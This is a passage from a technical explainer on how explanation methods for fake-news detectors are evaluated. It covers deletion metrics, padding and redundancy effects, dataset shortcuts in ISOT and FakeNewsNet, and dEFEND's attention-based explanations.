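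A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, which means the detector relied on the highlighted words, and low sufficiency, which means those words alone were nearly enough for its prediction.

Both depend on the choice of $k$. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids relying on a single cut-off by deleting the words one after another and averaging the falls:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[f(x)-f(x\text{ without the top }i\text{ words})\right]$$

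The fourth measure is the number of deletions it takes to flip the label.

Suppose one explanation of "Masks cause toxicity" ranks the words as SHAP does, with "toxicity" first and "masks" last, and a poor explanation reverses the order. The headline's score is 0.80. With $k=m=2$ and a threshold of 0.5, the measures are:

| Ranking | Scores after one and two deletions | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AOPC | Deletions to flip |
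|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxicity, cause, masks | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| masks, cause, toxicity | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2 |

Comprehensiveness doesn't distinguish between the two rankings because the high score requires both "cause" and "toxicity", and both rankings delete "cause" by the second step. The better of the two rankings does better on the other three measures, so it makes sense to report several, as Siwek and colleagues do.

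### SHAP wins on one network, Integrated Gradients on the other

Siwek and colleagues trained both detectors on the ISOT articles, cutting or padding each article to 750 words. One detector is a recurrent network, and the other is a convolutional network that detects patterns in five-word windows and averages the results. LIME used about 1,000 masked copies per article, SHAP used 100, and Integrated Gradients used 32 to 50 steps. The team deleted words by replacing them with the padding symbol used to fill short articles.

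| Detector | Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AOPC | Deletions to flip | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | SHAP | 0.086 | 0.491 | 0.473 | 9.47 | 4.69 |
| Recurrent | LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.440 | 9.65 | 4.45 |
| Recurrent | Integrated Gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 | 0.441 | 9.85 | 24.34 |
| Convolutional | SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.528 | 4.93 | 1.25 |
| Convolutional | LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 | 0.616 | 4.95 | 0.74 |
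| Convolutional | Integrated Gradients | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.650 | 4.78 | 0.16 |

SHAP scores best on all four measures for the recurrent network, and Integrated Gradients scores best on all four for the convolutional one. Integrated Gradients is also the fastest method on the convolutional network but takes 156 times as long on the recurrent one. This is probably because a recurrent network must compute gradients through 750 positions one after another, while a convolutional network handles them in parallel.

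Some of the differences between methods are tiny. The average numbers of deletions are all multiples of one sixtieth, so the sample was probably 60 articles (or a multiple of 60). An average AOPC over 60 articles would have a standard error of about 0.06 if the scores of single articles varied as widely as possible between 0 and 1. The error of a difference between two methods is probably smaller, because they explained the same articles. Still, SHAP's lead of 0.03 in AOPC on the recurrent network could easily be chance. The lead of Integrated Gradients over SHAP on the convolutional network is more convincing, at 0.12 in AOPC and 0.16 in comprehensiveness.

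Siwek and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two networks, so the table doesn't show that the convolutional network is easier to explain. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show why such comparisons can mislead in *Normalized AOPC*. They tried every possible order of deletion on short reviews to find the best AOPC that any explanation could achieve. This maximum averaged about 0.3 for one model and about 0.8 for another, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. When they rescaled the scores to each model's own limits, the ranking of models changed a lot, but the ranking of explanation methods within a model mostly stayed the same.

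### Which probability fell?

*ERASER* measures the fall in the probability of the label that the detector predicted. In the formulas of Siwek and colleagues, $f$ is instead the probability of the positive class, which in their data is "real", for every article. This reverses the sign of the score only for articles the detector labels fake. Deleting "toxicity" and "cause", the words a good explanation highlights, raises the probability that "Masks cause toxicity" is real from 0.20 to 0.70, so its comprehensiveness is −0.50. If the sample also contains a real article whose probability falls by 0.50, the average is zero, even though the explanation found the right words in both articles.

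Something like this seems to have happened. The team says AOPC usually covers the same $k$ deletions as comprehensiveness, in which case the last fall in the AOPC average equals the comprehensiveness. If the score keeps falling as words are deleted, the last fall from the original score is also the largest, so AOPC can't be higher than comprehensiveness. Yet it is higher in all six rows of the table. For Integrated Gradients on the recurrent network, the average fall is 0.441 and the final one is 0.014, so the score would have to drop sharply and then recover almost completely.

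Such recoveries do occur. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, masked words in "The beautiful images and solemn words", part of a positive film review. Masking three words lowered the probability of "positive" from 99% to 72%, but masking five brought it back to 95%. But it seems unlikely that this happened in nearly every article. A simpler explanation is that the program used the predicted label for AOPC and the probability of "real" for comprehensiveness, so that rises and falls cancelled out only in comprehensiveness. The two measures may also have used different numbers of deletions. The paper doesn't state $k$, so the cause remains unclear.

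If the signs did cancel, the comprehensiveness column can't rank the methods. SHAP's 0.086 on the recurrent network might only mean that its deletions affected real articles a little more than fake ones. The same doubt applies to the 0.287 for Integrated Gradients on the convolutional network, though the number of deletions to flip doesn't depend on the sign and also puts Integrated Gradients first there, by a very small margin. (This measure has a gap of its own, since the formula gives no value for an article whose label never flips.)

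Using the predicted label would fix the signs, but the two classes can still behave differently. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found that deletion tests often worked well for one class and poorly for another. They suspect that a model can learn to associate the filler value with one class, so inserting it strengthens that prediction instead of weakening it. They propose subtracting half the difference between the two classes' scores from their average. A method that scores 1 on fake articles and 0 on real ones would then get 0 instead of 0.5. Their experiments used measurements over time, not text, but a padding symbol is also a filler value, so the same problem could arise with text.

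### Padding in the middle of an article

Siwek and colleagues trained their detectors on input where padding appeared only as a block next to a short article. The deletion test scatters padding among the words, and the sufficiency test goes further, leaving only a few words in a sequence of 750 positions and filling the rest with padding. If the score falls, the cause may be the loss of words the detector relied on or only the unfamiliar arrangement of padding.

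The recurrent network's sufficiency values seem to reflect a reaction to the padding. They are close to 0.50 for all three methods of choosing words, as expected if half of the articles are real and the detector labels every text that is mostly padding as fake. Giving the detector only padding could test this. The team acknowledges that padding can produce unnatural examples and distort the results, especially for recurrent networks, and advises using the scores only to compare methods.

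These tests may also skew comparisons between methods. According to *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024), tests that replace words with padding favour methods that pick words far from padding in meaning. This suits Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each gradient by the distance from a baseline, here a text of pure padding. That advantage may have helped it win on the convolutional network, but it can't fully explain the win, since the method had the same advantage on the recurrent network and lost.

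Siwek and colleagues rank words by the absolute size of their attribution, which causes another problem. The top words of a fake article can include some that push the detector strongly towards "real", and deleting those makes it more confident that the article is fake. An explanation therefore scores lower for correctly highlighting such words.

Sundararajan and colleagues had already given up on such tests in 2017, because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the effects of unnatural inputs, a faulty model and a faulty explanation. They derived their method from formal requirements instead. But formal requirements can't show whether an explanation found the right words in a particular article, which deletion can test, though only roughly.

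A simple improvement is to also delete the same number of random words and check whether deleting the highlighted ones has a larger effect. Siwek and colleagues report no such comparison, although they conclude that all three methods capture the core signal about equally well. *SHAP in Fake News Detection*, a master's thesis by Guettl (2023), includes one for BERT models trained on LIAR, on another fake news dataset and on film reviews. On the second dataset, where the detector was 98% accurate, deleting up to 14 words chosen by SHAP lowered accuracy clearly more than deleting random words. On LIAR, where the detector was only 56% accurate, the first three deletions made no clear difference.

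None of these problems requires bad intentions, but people can also build models whose explanations mislead.

### Portuguese news: confidence barely moves

Vicentini and colleagues trained BERTimbau, a Portuguese version of BERT, on two Brazilian collections, Fake.Br (2016 to 2018) and FakeRecogna (2019 to 2021). For each collection, they trained one detector on the original text and one on the text with stop words (very common words such as "de", meaning "of") removed, because they expected some fake news to be poorly written. They then picked 37 to 40 articles for each detector and deleted the word that LIME or Integrated Gradients ranked highest, then the top two, and so on up to the top five.

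| Training data | Accuracy | Confidence after deleting LIME's words | Confidence after deleting Integrated Gradients' words |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeRecogna, all words | 99.45% | 0.972 after three deletions, 0.497 after four | mostly above 0.92 |
| FakeRecogna, no stop words | 95.51% | stable | 0.93 at first, about 0.90 later |
| Fake.Br, all words | 99.10% | 0.968 at first, 0.960 after five deletions | mostly above 0.92 |
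| Fake.Br, no stop words | 96.04% | stable | mostly above 0.92 |

In seven of the eight tests, deleting the supposedly most important words made almost no difference. The exception is LIME on the FakeRecogna detector trained on all words, which Vicentini and colleagues take as a sign that LIME's explanations are more accurate there. The pattern is strange, however, because deleting LIME's top three words had no effect, apart from a slight initial rise in confidence, and then deleting the fourth cut average confidence almost in half. About half of the articles would have to lose nearly all their confidence at exactly the fourth word to produce that drop. This could be a real effect, but an error in that step of the experiment seems at least as likely, so the test would be worth repeating before anyone prefers LIME because of it.

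The two methods also contradicted each other on individual words. In a true article, Integrated Gradients scored the name of the fact-checking agency Lupa as evidence for "fake", while LIME scored it as evidence for "real". Deleting only "Lupa" and running the detector again would have shown whether the word moved the score toward "fake" or "real".

Vicentini and colleagues conclude that the detectors use the whole text and give little weight to individual keywords. That is plausible, since fake articles in the two collections average 92 words and real ones 120, so five words are about a twentieth of a text. Guettl also suggests that detecting fake news may require more words than judging a film review, where a few words are often enough.

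But the methods may also simply have picked the wrong words. The study has no random deletions to compare with, so this remains possible.

Another possible reason is that probabilities close to 1 hide large changes. A neural detector, like the toy one at the start, converts a sum $s$ into a probability. If $s$ falls from 6 to 4, a third of the evidence is gone, but the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. The detector was highly confident on half of the articles in the study, which makes small changes even more likely. Reporting $s$ would show whether the words mattered.

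It may also be unreasonable to expect a large fall. Crothers and colleagues tested a detector of toxic comments on Wikipedia, where about nine in ten comments are harmless. For 86% of the comments, the label never changed, however many words they masked. Deleting words from a polite comment doesn't make it an insult, so the detector was arguably right to keep the same label. Similarly, a true article with five words missing is usually still true. In such cases, the measure penalises an explanation that may be correct.

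### Redundant evidence

Articles are often repetitive, and any one of several parts may be enough to produce a detector's verdict. *Double Trouble* (2021) gives the example "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age", which a classifier labels as positive with a confidence of 1.0. Removing any single word leaves the confidence at 1.0.

Suppose a detector gives a text a score of 0.90 if it contains at least one of the words "hoax" and "exposed", and 0.10 otherwise. For a text with both words, SHAP assigns 0.40 to each, because the first word added raises the score by 0.80, the second adds nothing, and SHAP averages over both orders. These values describe the detector fairly. Yet deleting only one of the words leaves the score at 0.90, so comprehensiveness is zero at $k=1$. Setting $k=2$ deletes both words and lowers the score to 0.10, but an article might contain ten such words, and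 comprehensiveness would then be zero for any $k$ below ten.

Edin and colleagues show that even a perfect ranking doesn't solve this. They compared two invented models, each with four inputs grouped into two pairs. The best possible AOPC was 0.6 when either input in a pair was enough to add that pair's share of the score, and 0.925 when both were required.

To detect redundancy, one can run the detector with both words, with each one alone and with neither, and calculate

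$$I=f(\text{both})-f(\text{first})-f(\text{second})+f(\text{neither})$$

For "hoax" and "exposed" this is 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.10 = −0.80. A negative value means the words duplicate each other. For "cause" and "toxicity" it is 0.70 − 0.20 − 0.30 + 0.20 = +0.40, which means they work together.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a measure of this kind on a Portuguese classifier that recognises what a user wants. The experimenters inserted invented words into the training data, so they knew what each word should do. Some pairs were interchangeable, some worked only together, and one word was enough by itself. The measure identified the interchangeable pairs in every test item, but the single word in only 35% to 38% of cases and the pairs that worked together in 3% to 6%. It could therefore help explain why confidence barely changed in the Brazilian study, but it would be much less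 reliable for finding combinations like "cause" and "toxicity".

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, deal with redundancy by retraining. They mask the 10% of words ranked most important throughout the dataset, retrain the model, rank the remaining words again, and repeat. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", the first round might remove "great" and the second "liked". If the model ends up less accurate than one trained on texts with random words masked, they count the explanation method as faithful to some degree. Retraining also means that masked text is no longer unfamiliar input for the model.

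In one study, none of the four methods tested, including Integrated Gradients, was consistently the best across eight datasets and two kinds of model. This agrees with the split result of Siwek and colleagues. Integrated Gradients took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient and was rarely worth it.

The drawback is that each round tests a new model rather than the detector people use. Training time is less of an obstacle for detectors of this size. Vicentini and colleagues' detectors took 36 to 61 minutes to train, so nine rounds would take about five and a half to nine hours for each detector and method.

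### Deleting every stop word

Vicentini and colleagues also ran what amounts to a much larger deletion test. When they removed all stop words from the articles given to detectors trained on all words, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. So deletion does affect the Fake.Br detector, although its confidence was still 0.96 after LIME's top five words were removed. Perhaps it relies on many small words at once, which no list of five can capture.

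The reverse experiment casts doubt on this reading. The accuracy of the Fake.Br detector trained without stop words also fell to about 50% when the stop words were restored, although no evidence was missing from the text. Unfamiliar input alone can evidently cause such a drop. This strengthens the objection to padding, because a deletion test also measures how a detector handles texts unlike those it was trained on.

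The detectors also did badly on unfamiliar news. When the team tested each one on the other collection, it lost at least 16% of its performance, whether or not the test articles included stop words. The Fake.Br detector trained without stop words fell from 96% to 52% when only the collection changed. The explanations point to a possible reason. Words about politics mostly counted towards "real" in detectors trained on FakeRecogna and towards "fake" in those trained on Fake.Br. A deletion test on one collection can confirm that a detector relies on a politician's name, but it can't show whether that name will be linked to the same label in later news.

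## Finding shortcuts in the training data

Developers can probably use explanations more directly than anyone else. Explanations can help them find *shortcuts*, which are features that predict the label in one dataset but have nothing to do with whether an article is true. For example, if a detector scores 99% because it recognises a publisher, the highlighted words may include the publisher's name, and the developers can then change the data and retrain the detector.

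### How ISOT gives away its labels

All the real articles in ISOT come from Reuters, so the agency's name is almost enough to predict the label. *FakeSwarm* (2023) reports that texts beginning with the name were always real, and its team removed it before training. Siwek and colleagues, writing three years later, list "revealing artifacts" among the benefits of explanations but don't discuss this problem. The article they use to illustrate Integrated Gradients still contains the words "reuters has not edited the statements".

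Verma measured what each giveaway is worth to a simple detector with one weight per word. The measure is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of items labelled fake that really are fake) with recall $R$ (the share of fake items that the detector finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These are the results on a scale from 0 to 100:

| What the detector learns from | F1 |
|---|---|
| The subject heading only, no text | 100.0 |
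| Title and text, unchanged | 99.4 |
| Without duplicate articles | 98.7 |
| Without the name "Reuters" | 98.9 |
| Without either | 98.1 |
| Without either, and only 543 training articles | 93.3 |
| Without either, and without the 1,000 strongest words | 92.6 |

The first row is perfect because ISOT assigns every article a subject, and the two subjects used for Reuters articles are never used for fake ones. Some researchers have overlooked this. *FakeSwarm* describes the subjects as overlapping and therefore useless for telling the classes apart. Siwek and colleagues also list both Reuters subjects under fake news, but their fake column adds up to 44,898 articles, the size of the whole corpus. ISOT is also among the datasets in which the publication date predicts the label much too well, according to *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024).

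Removing the agency's name lowers the detector's score by only half a point, so a developer who saw "Reuters" in an explanation and deleted it would have fixed very little. The strongest remaining signs of real news include "said" and the days of the week, and those of fake news include "video", "featured image" and "getty images". These words reflect differences in how a news agency and a website present their articles, which appear throughout the text.

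*SoK* (2023), a review of the field, tested whether such a detector notices false facts. It used a published neural detector that was 99.5% accurate on ISOT. Given new articles that were all true, the detector correctly labelled 73% of 100 from Reuters and 67% of 100 from The New York Times. Half of each set were then falsified by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, while keeping the style. Accuracy fell to about 50% on both sets. A detector that didn't react to the edits would also score about 50% on the Reuters set, because it would be right about 73% of the true articles and 27% of the false ones. It is less clear whether Reuters style in particular matters, because the difference in accuracy between the two outlets' true articles was not statistically significant.

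Other datasets have the same weakness. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) used a dataset in which every article has the label of its outlet. Their best model was 96.9% accurate when the same outlets appeared in training and testing, but 80.4% accurate when the test outlets were new. They then gave each outlet a random label, so the model could succeed only by recognising the outlet. The model still reached 95.0% accuracy.

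### Explain, clean, retrain

*Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement* (2025) uses explanations to try to repair a detector. The team trained RoBERTa on the Constraint dataset and used SHAP to see which parts of the texts most influenced its output. They inspected the plots by eye to decide which influential features should not have mattered. These were mostly URLs, emoticons and names such as "Rwanda" and "Netflix". The team deleted the URLs and emoticons, replaced each name with a general label for its category, such as country or company, and retrained the model.

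They did this with three training datasets and tested each detector on its own dataset and on outside ones. Scores on the detectors' own datasets fell by 1.55, 0 and 8.85 points. On outside datasets, F1 rose by an average of 39.32%, 77.68% and 80.34%, depending on the training dataset.

The gains are relative, while the losses at home are in points. In one outside test, F1 rose from 31.49 to 54.00. That is 22.51 points, but

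$$\frac{54.00-31.49}{31.49}\approx 71.48\%$$

The 77.68% average gain also contains a mistake. The table lists one of the gains behind it as 1.29%, but the scores next to it give about 35%, which would raise the average to about 95%. The percentages in the text also differ from those in the tables, so the scores themselves are safer to rely on.

Correcting the average makes the method look better, but the low starting scores are a bigger problem. Before the cleaning, some detectors had an F1 between 25 and 31 on outside data. Random guessing would score about 50 if half of the items were fake, so the rise from 31.49 to 54.00 may have taken a detector from worse than chance to roughly chance.

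Scores this low often mean that a detector gives almost every item the same label. Verma trained a DistilBERT detector on some ISOT subjects and tested it on others, and it labelled nearly everything as fake, with an F1 of 25.9. With the best possible threshold, the same detector would have scored 80.2 without any retraining. The cleaned detectors may owe part of their improvement to a better balance of labels rather than to better separation of fake and real items. Reporting how often each detector ranks a fake item above a real one would help to settle this, because that measure doesn't depend on the threshold.

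Comparing scores before and after cleaning also can't show how much SHAP contributed. Developers often delete URLs and emoticons anyway, and *FakeSwarm* seems to have found the Reuters problem just by looking at the articles. Measuring SHAP's contribution would require a third detector, trained on data cleaned by someone who hadn't seen the explanations.

### Is a politician's name a shortcut or evidence?

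SHAP can show that "Rwanda" influences a score, but not whether it should. The 2025 study calls a feature spurious if it influences the model but is "not significant in the problem domain". Someone has to decide what is significant, and here the researchers did. They were surely right that emoticons are generally insignificant, but a URL can be evidence, since it may lead to a health ministry or to a known hoax site.

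Checking features by eye also tends to catch only those that look out of place. "Netflix" stands out because it seems unrelated to lying. "Said" is one of the strongest shortcuts in ISOT, but it is easy to overlook because it is an ordinary word in any news report.

Names are the hardest case. In FakeNewsNet, a dataset of political and celebrity news, Zhou and colleagues found that the words that counted most towards "unreliable" included "trump", "brad" and "pitt". They attribute this to how fact-checkers choose stories, because most of the unreliable articles had clickbait titles about celebrities. The name may still be evidence, though. If people invent more stories about Brad Pitt than about other actors, a new story about him is a little more likely to be false.

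The link a detector learns between a name and fake news depends on how its training stories were chosen. Suppose fact-checkers examine 500 stories about a senator, mostly dubious ones, and find that 400 are fake. A detector trained on these stories learns that the senator's name means an 80% chance of "fake". If newspapers and websites publish 10,000 stories about the senator and only those 400 are fake, the true figure is 4%. The detector's estimate reflects which stories the fact-checkers chose, so it will wrongly suspect a lot of accurate reporting about the senator.

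*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) defines a shortcut as a learned rule that we wouldn't expect to hold if the data changed slightly. This definition is more useful than "looks irrelevant" because it can be tested. A developer can check whether a person's name appears with the same label in a second collection, from other fact-checkers or another year. Words about politics failed that test in the two Brazilian collections, where they counted towards opposite labels. A name that passed might be worth keeping as weak evidence, though an editor could still refuse to let it count against a story.

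Replacing names can also remove information a detector needs. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki" as an example of misinformation that requires factual knowledge to detect. Replacement turns both this sentence and the true one about Athens into something like "The capital of COUNTRY is CITY", so no detector can tell them apart. This matters little for a model that only reacts to wording, but a system that looks up evidence needs the names for its search.

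### What highlighted words can't show

Word-level explanations are good at finding shortcuts that consist of a single word. Bastings and colleagues tested this by inserting invented tokens into film reviews and Wikipedia comments so that the token determined the label, then training BERT on a mixture of these and ordinary texts. The model labelled almost all the altered texts correctly, while a model that had never seen the tokens was right half of the time. This showed that BERT relied on the tokens, so the researchers knew which token an explanation should rank first.

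LIME, with 3,000 altered copies per text, ranked the shortcut token first in 98% to 100% of cases. When the label depended on two tokens together or on their order, only 59% to 88% of its top two tokens were correct. Integrated Gradients did worse than LIME on BERT in nearly all of these tests, even in its best configuration. Simply measuring the gradient's size did best on BERT, at 87% or more in every test, but it found only about half of the paired tokens in a recurrent network. The comparison did not include SHAP.

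A developer with a real detector doesn't know in advance what shortcuts, if any, it has learned, and explanation methods can disagree. In one film review, one method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, and another gave it the lowest. Someone who suspected that the model relied on actors' names could have found evidence for or against this, depending on which method they used.

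Bastings and colleagues limited their test to words for a reason. They doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. Length is an extreme example. Take an invented detector that gives every article of more than 300 words a score of 0.90 and every shorter one 0.10. In an article of 400 words, deleting any single word changes nothing. SHAP treats all the words alike, because only their number matters, and divides the difference of 0.80 equally:

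$$\frac{0.90-0.10}{400}=0.002$$

The values are correct and add up to the right total, but the user sees 400 equally pale words and has no reason to suspect that length matters.

Style is easier to find because it leaves traces in particular words. "Said" and "Tuesday" look harmless in a single article, but someone who knows newsrooms might recognise a news agency and a website in a list of the detector's strongest words, with "said" and the weekdays on one side and "featured image" and "getty images" on the other. To find such patterns, a developer should collect explanations from many articles, or read the weights directly if the model is simple enough. Removing the style is harder. The detector still worked after Verma deleted 1,000 words, and deleting many more would leave little of the articles.

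A topic shortcut can go unnoticed for a similar reason, since readers expect to see topic words highlighted in a news story. Verma's DistilBERT detector, which labelled nearly everything on new subjects as fake, had an F1 of 99.95 on validation articles about the old ones. Its developers could not have spotted the problem from that score, and seeing the names of American politicians highlighted would hardly have alarmed them.

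### Finding shortcuts without explanations

Wan and colleagues look for shortcuts by rearranging the data. To test whether a detector relies on sentiment, they might train it on fake items that are mostly negative and real items that are mostly positive, then test it on the reverse. As a control, they train the same detector on a random sample of equal size. They did this for sentiment, style, topic and perplexity (how predictable the wording is to a language model) on 16 datasets. On one set of factual claims, a detector built on the language model DeBERTa was 97.8% accurate with random training data, but 14.1% accurate when the link between style and truth was reversed between training and testing. Accuracy so far below 50% means that the detector had learned to rely on style.

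The results varied a lot, and on some datasets the reversal made no difference or helped. The test also creates much of the link that it measures, so it shows that a detector will learn a shortcut when the data contain one, but not whether a detector trained on the original data did so. Explaining the original detector could help answer that, at least for shortcuts that show up in words.

To reduce reliance on shortcuts, Wan and colleagues have a language model paraphrase the training texts, summarise their facts and make their tone neutral, so that style and sentiment vary less with the label. This made the detectors they tried more robust to shortcuts that a language model had added to the texts. The method doesn't try to identify the words behind a shortcut, so it can deal with features that no highlighted word would reveal, but it depends on the language model not changing the facts.

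Verma recommends simpler checks that each take a few minutes on an ordinary processor: train a detector on everything except the text, train one on 1% or 2% of the articles, count the duplicates, and test on topics or publishers that were not in the training data. On ISOT, the first check would have exposed the subject headings before anyone had explained a prediction.

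## Attention weights: dEFEND and the dispute over what they show

Highlighting a word can show what a detector reacted to, but a comment from someone who knows the subject can tell readers something that isn't in the article. The detector in *dEFEND* (Shu, Cui and colleagues, 2019) takes an article and its readers' comments as input and ranks both by attention weight. One example is an invented quotation in which the politician Mike Pence calls Michelle Obama the most vulgar first lady ever. One commenter gave readers grounds for doubting the story by asking "Where did Pence say this?" and reporting having seen him on television that morning saying nothing of the kind. Another comment, "Pence is absolutely right", gives no such grounds.

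The training data label each story as fake or real but don't mark which comments are good explanations. Shu and colleagues reason that comments which explain why a story is fake should also help to detect it, so training should give them large weights. That may be true, but a comment can also help the detector without explaining why a story is fake, as "Unbelievable!!!" would if people wrote it mostly under fake stories.

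### From words to two weighted averages

dEFEND starts with single words. A recurrent network reads each sentence forwards and backwards and produces a list of numbers $h_t$ for every word, which also reflects the words around it. An attention mechanism then gives each word a weight:

$$u_t=\tanh(Wh_t+b),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\exp(u_t\cdot u_w)}{\sum_k\exp(u_k\cdot u_w)}$$

Training determines $W$, $b$ and the vector $u_w$. The weighted average $\sum_t\alpha_t h_t$ represents the sentence. A second recurrent network processes these averages in order, so the final vector $s_i$ of a sentence also contains information from neighbouring sentences. Comments go through only the word-level steps, so each comment vector $c_j$ depends on that comment alone.

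The next step is co-attention, which weights the sentences in the light of the comments and the comments in the light of the sentences. (Jiasen Lu and colleagues had introduced it in 2016 for answering questions about images.) Let the columns of $S$ be the sentence vectors and the columns of $C$ the comment vectors. The affinity matrix

$$F=\tanh(C^{\top}W_lS)$$

has one row per comment and one column per sentence, and a high value means that the two match. Two further formulas mix each side with the other:

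$$H^s=\tanh\left(W_sS+(W_cC)F\right),\qquad H^c=\tanh\left(W_cC+(W_sS)F^{\top}\right)$$

The attention weights come from these through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one:

$$a^s=\text{softmax}(w_s^{\top}H^s),\qquad a^c=\text{softmax}(w_c^{\top}H^c)$$

Finally, dEFEND averages the sentences with the weights $a^s$ and the comments with the weights $a^c$, joins the two averages, and computes the probabilities of "real" and "fake":

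$$\hat s=\sum_i a^s_i s_i,\qquad \hat c=\sum_j a^c_j c_j,\qquad \hat y=\text{softmax}\left([\hat s,\hat c]W_f+b_f\right)$$

The explanation is a list of the sentences with the largest $a^s$ and the comments with the largest $a^c$.

### Two sentences and two comments

Take a short post with the mask claim as its first sentence and "Many shops now require masks" as its second. A nurse comments that she wears a mask for twelve hours a day, and someone else writes "Share this with everyone". In this toy version, each vector has only two numbers, all of them invented:

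| Text | Vector |
|---|---|
| Sentence 1 (oxygen and toxicity) | (1.0, 0.0) |
| Sentence 2 (shops) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Comment 1 (nurse) | (1.0, 0.5) |
| Comment 2 ("Share this") | (0.1, 0.5) |

If $W_l$ is the identity matrix, each entry of the affinity matrix is the tanh of a dot product. The entry for the nurse's comment and the first sentence is then $\tanh(1.0)=0.76$.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
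|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Comment 2 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Suppose also that $W_s$ and $W_c$ pick out the first number of each vector. The first sentence contributes its own 1.0. Each comment adds its first number multiplied by its affinity with the sentence: 1.0 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.77. The tanh of the total, 1.77, is 0.94. The same steps give 0.54 for the second sentence, 0.95 for the nurse's comment and 0.24 for the other comment. If $w_s$ and $w_c$ both equal 2, the softmax gives the sentences weights of 0.69 and 0.31 and the comments weights of 0.81 and 0.19.

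The final layer multiplies and adds only once before its softmax, so we can split its sum into one part per text. The third column below, also invented, shows how much the final layer would add to the log-odds of "fake" if a text received all the attention on its side.

| Text | Attention weight | Score of its vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.69 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.31 | −0.5 | −0.16 |
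| Comment 1 | 0.81 | −0.5 | −0.41 |
| Comment 2 | 0.19 | 1.3 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 0.72. Adding a constant of 0.38 gives log-odds of 1.10, or a 0.75 probability of "fake". The nurse's comment has the largest weight in the table, but it lowers the score. A real detector could behave like this if, in its training data, calm personal reports appeared mostly under true stories and calls to share appeared mostly under fake ones.

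### How well dEFEND detects fake news

Shu and colleagues used FakeNewsNet, which has political stories checked by PolitiFact and celebrity stories checked by the website GossipCop. They trained on three quarters of the stories, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits.

| | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Stories (fake / true) | 270 / 145 | 2,230 / 3,586 |
| Comments per story, on average | 217 | 40 |
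| Always guessing the more common label | 0.651 | 0.617 |
| Best rival detector | 0.846 | 0.772 |
| dEFEND | 0.904 | 0.808 |

The best of the other detectors on PolitiFact, HPA-BLSTM, uses only the comments. A detector that uses only the article reached 0.837. Each split tests on a quarter of the PolitiFact stories, about 104, so dEFEND's lead over HPA-BLSTM is about six stories per split.

The team also removed parts of dEFEND to see what each contributes. Without the article, accuracy fell by 6.6% on PolitiFact and 6.8% on GossipCop. That version also replaced the weighted average of the comments with a plain one, so some of the loss may come from the missing attention. Another version kept both inputs but weighted sentences and comments separately, and it did worse than the full model. Co-attention therefore seems to help detection, but these results don't show whether its weights explain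 anything.

### Would a reader pick these comments?

Shu and colleagues evaluated the ranked sentences by comparing them with the output of ClaimBuster, a program that scores how much a sentence deserves a fact-check. ClaimBuster was trained on tens of thousands of labelled sentences from American election debates. On both collections, dEFEND's top five and top ten sentences matched ClaimBuster's better than those of the article-only detector or a random choice. On PolitiFact, the agreement rose above 0.8 (mean average precision, where 1 is perfect) if a sentence next to one of ClaimBuster's also counted as a match. This rule is generous, since five sentences and their neighbours can cover 15 positions in an article.

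To evaluate the comments, the team hired American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them 50 fake stories. For each story, three workers saw dEFEND's top five comments and HPA-BLSTM's top five, in random positions, and picked the better list. Shu and colleagues report that the workers picked dEFEND's list in 98 of 150 choices, or 65%.

Their breakdown by story doesn't match this number. dEFEND won 14 stories by three votes to none and 18 by two to one, and it lost 11 by two to one and 7 by three to none. That gives it 14 × 3 + 18 × 2 + 11 = 89 of the 150 votes, or 59%. Either way, dEFEND won 32 of the 50 stories, and the chance of winning at least that many by tossing a coin for each story is about 3%.

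Workers also rated every comment from 0 ("not explainable at all") to 4 ("highly explainable"). The team summarised the ratings with NDCG, a measure from search engine research that rewards putting the best items first. In its usual form it divides

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

by the value for the best possible order, where $r_i$ is the rating of the comment in position $i$. With only two comments, rated 4 and 1, the right order gives 4.63 and the wrong one 3.52, so the wrong order has an NDCG of 0.76. dEFEND's mean was 0.71 and HPA-BLSTM's 0.55, and dEFEND scored higher on 38 of the 50 stories. By another measure, 67% of dEFEND's top five comments were relevant, compared with 51% for HPA-BLSTM. This is better evidence than the vote between lists.

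All of these tests measure plausibility. ClaimBuster has no access to the detector, and the workers judged how well a comment explained a story, not how it had affected a score. An editor who picked five good comments by hand would beat dEFEND on the workers' test without running any detector. The workers may have preferred dEFEND's comments because the affinity matrix in its co-attention can favour comments that match the article's sentences, and people like explanations that are on topic. HPA-BLSTM can't do this because it never uses the article.

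One way to test faithfulness is to delete the top five comments and check whether the score falls more than it does after deleting five random ones. Shu and colleagues report no such test.

### A lead of 0.0006

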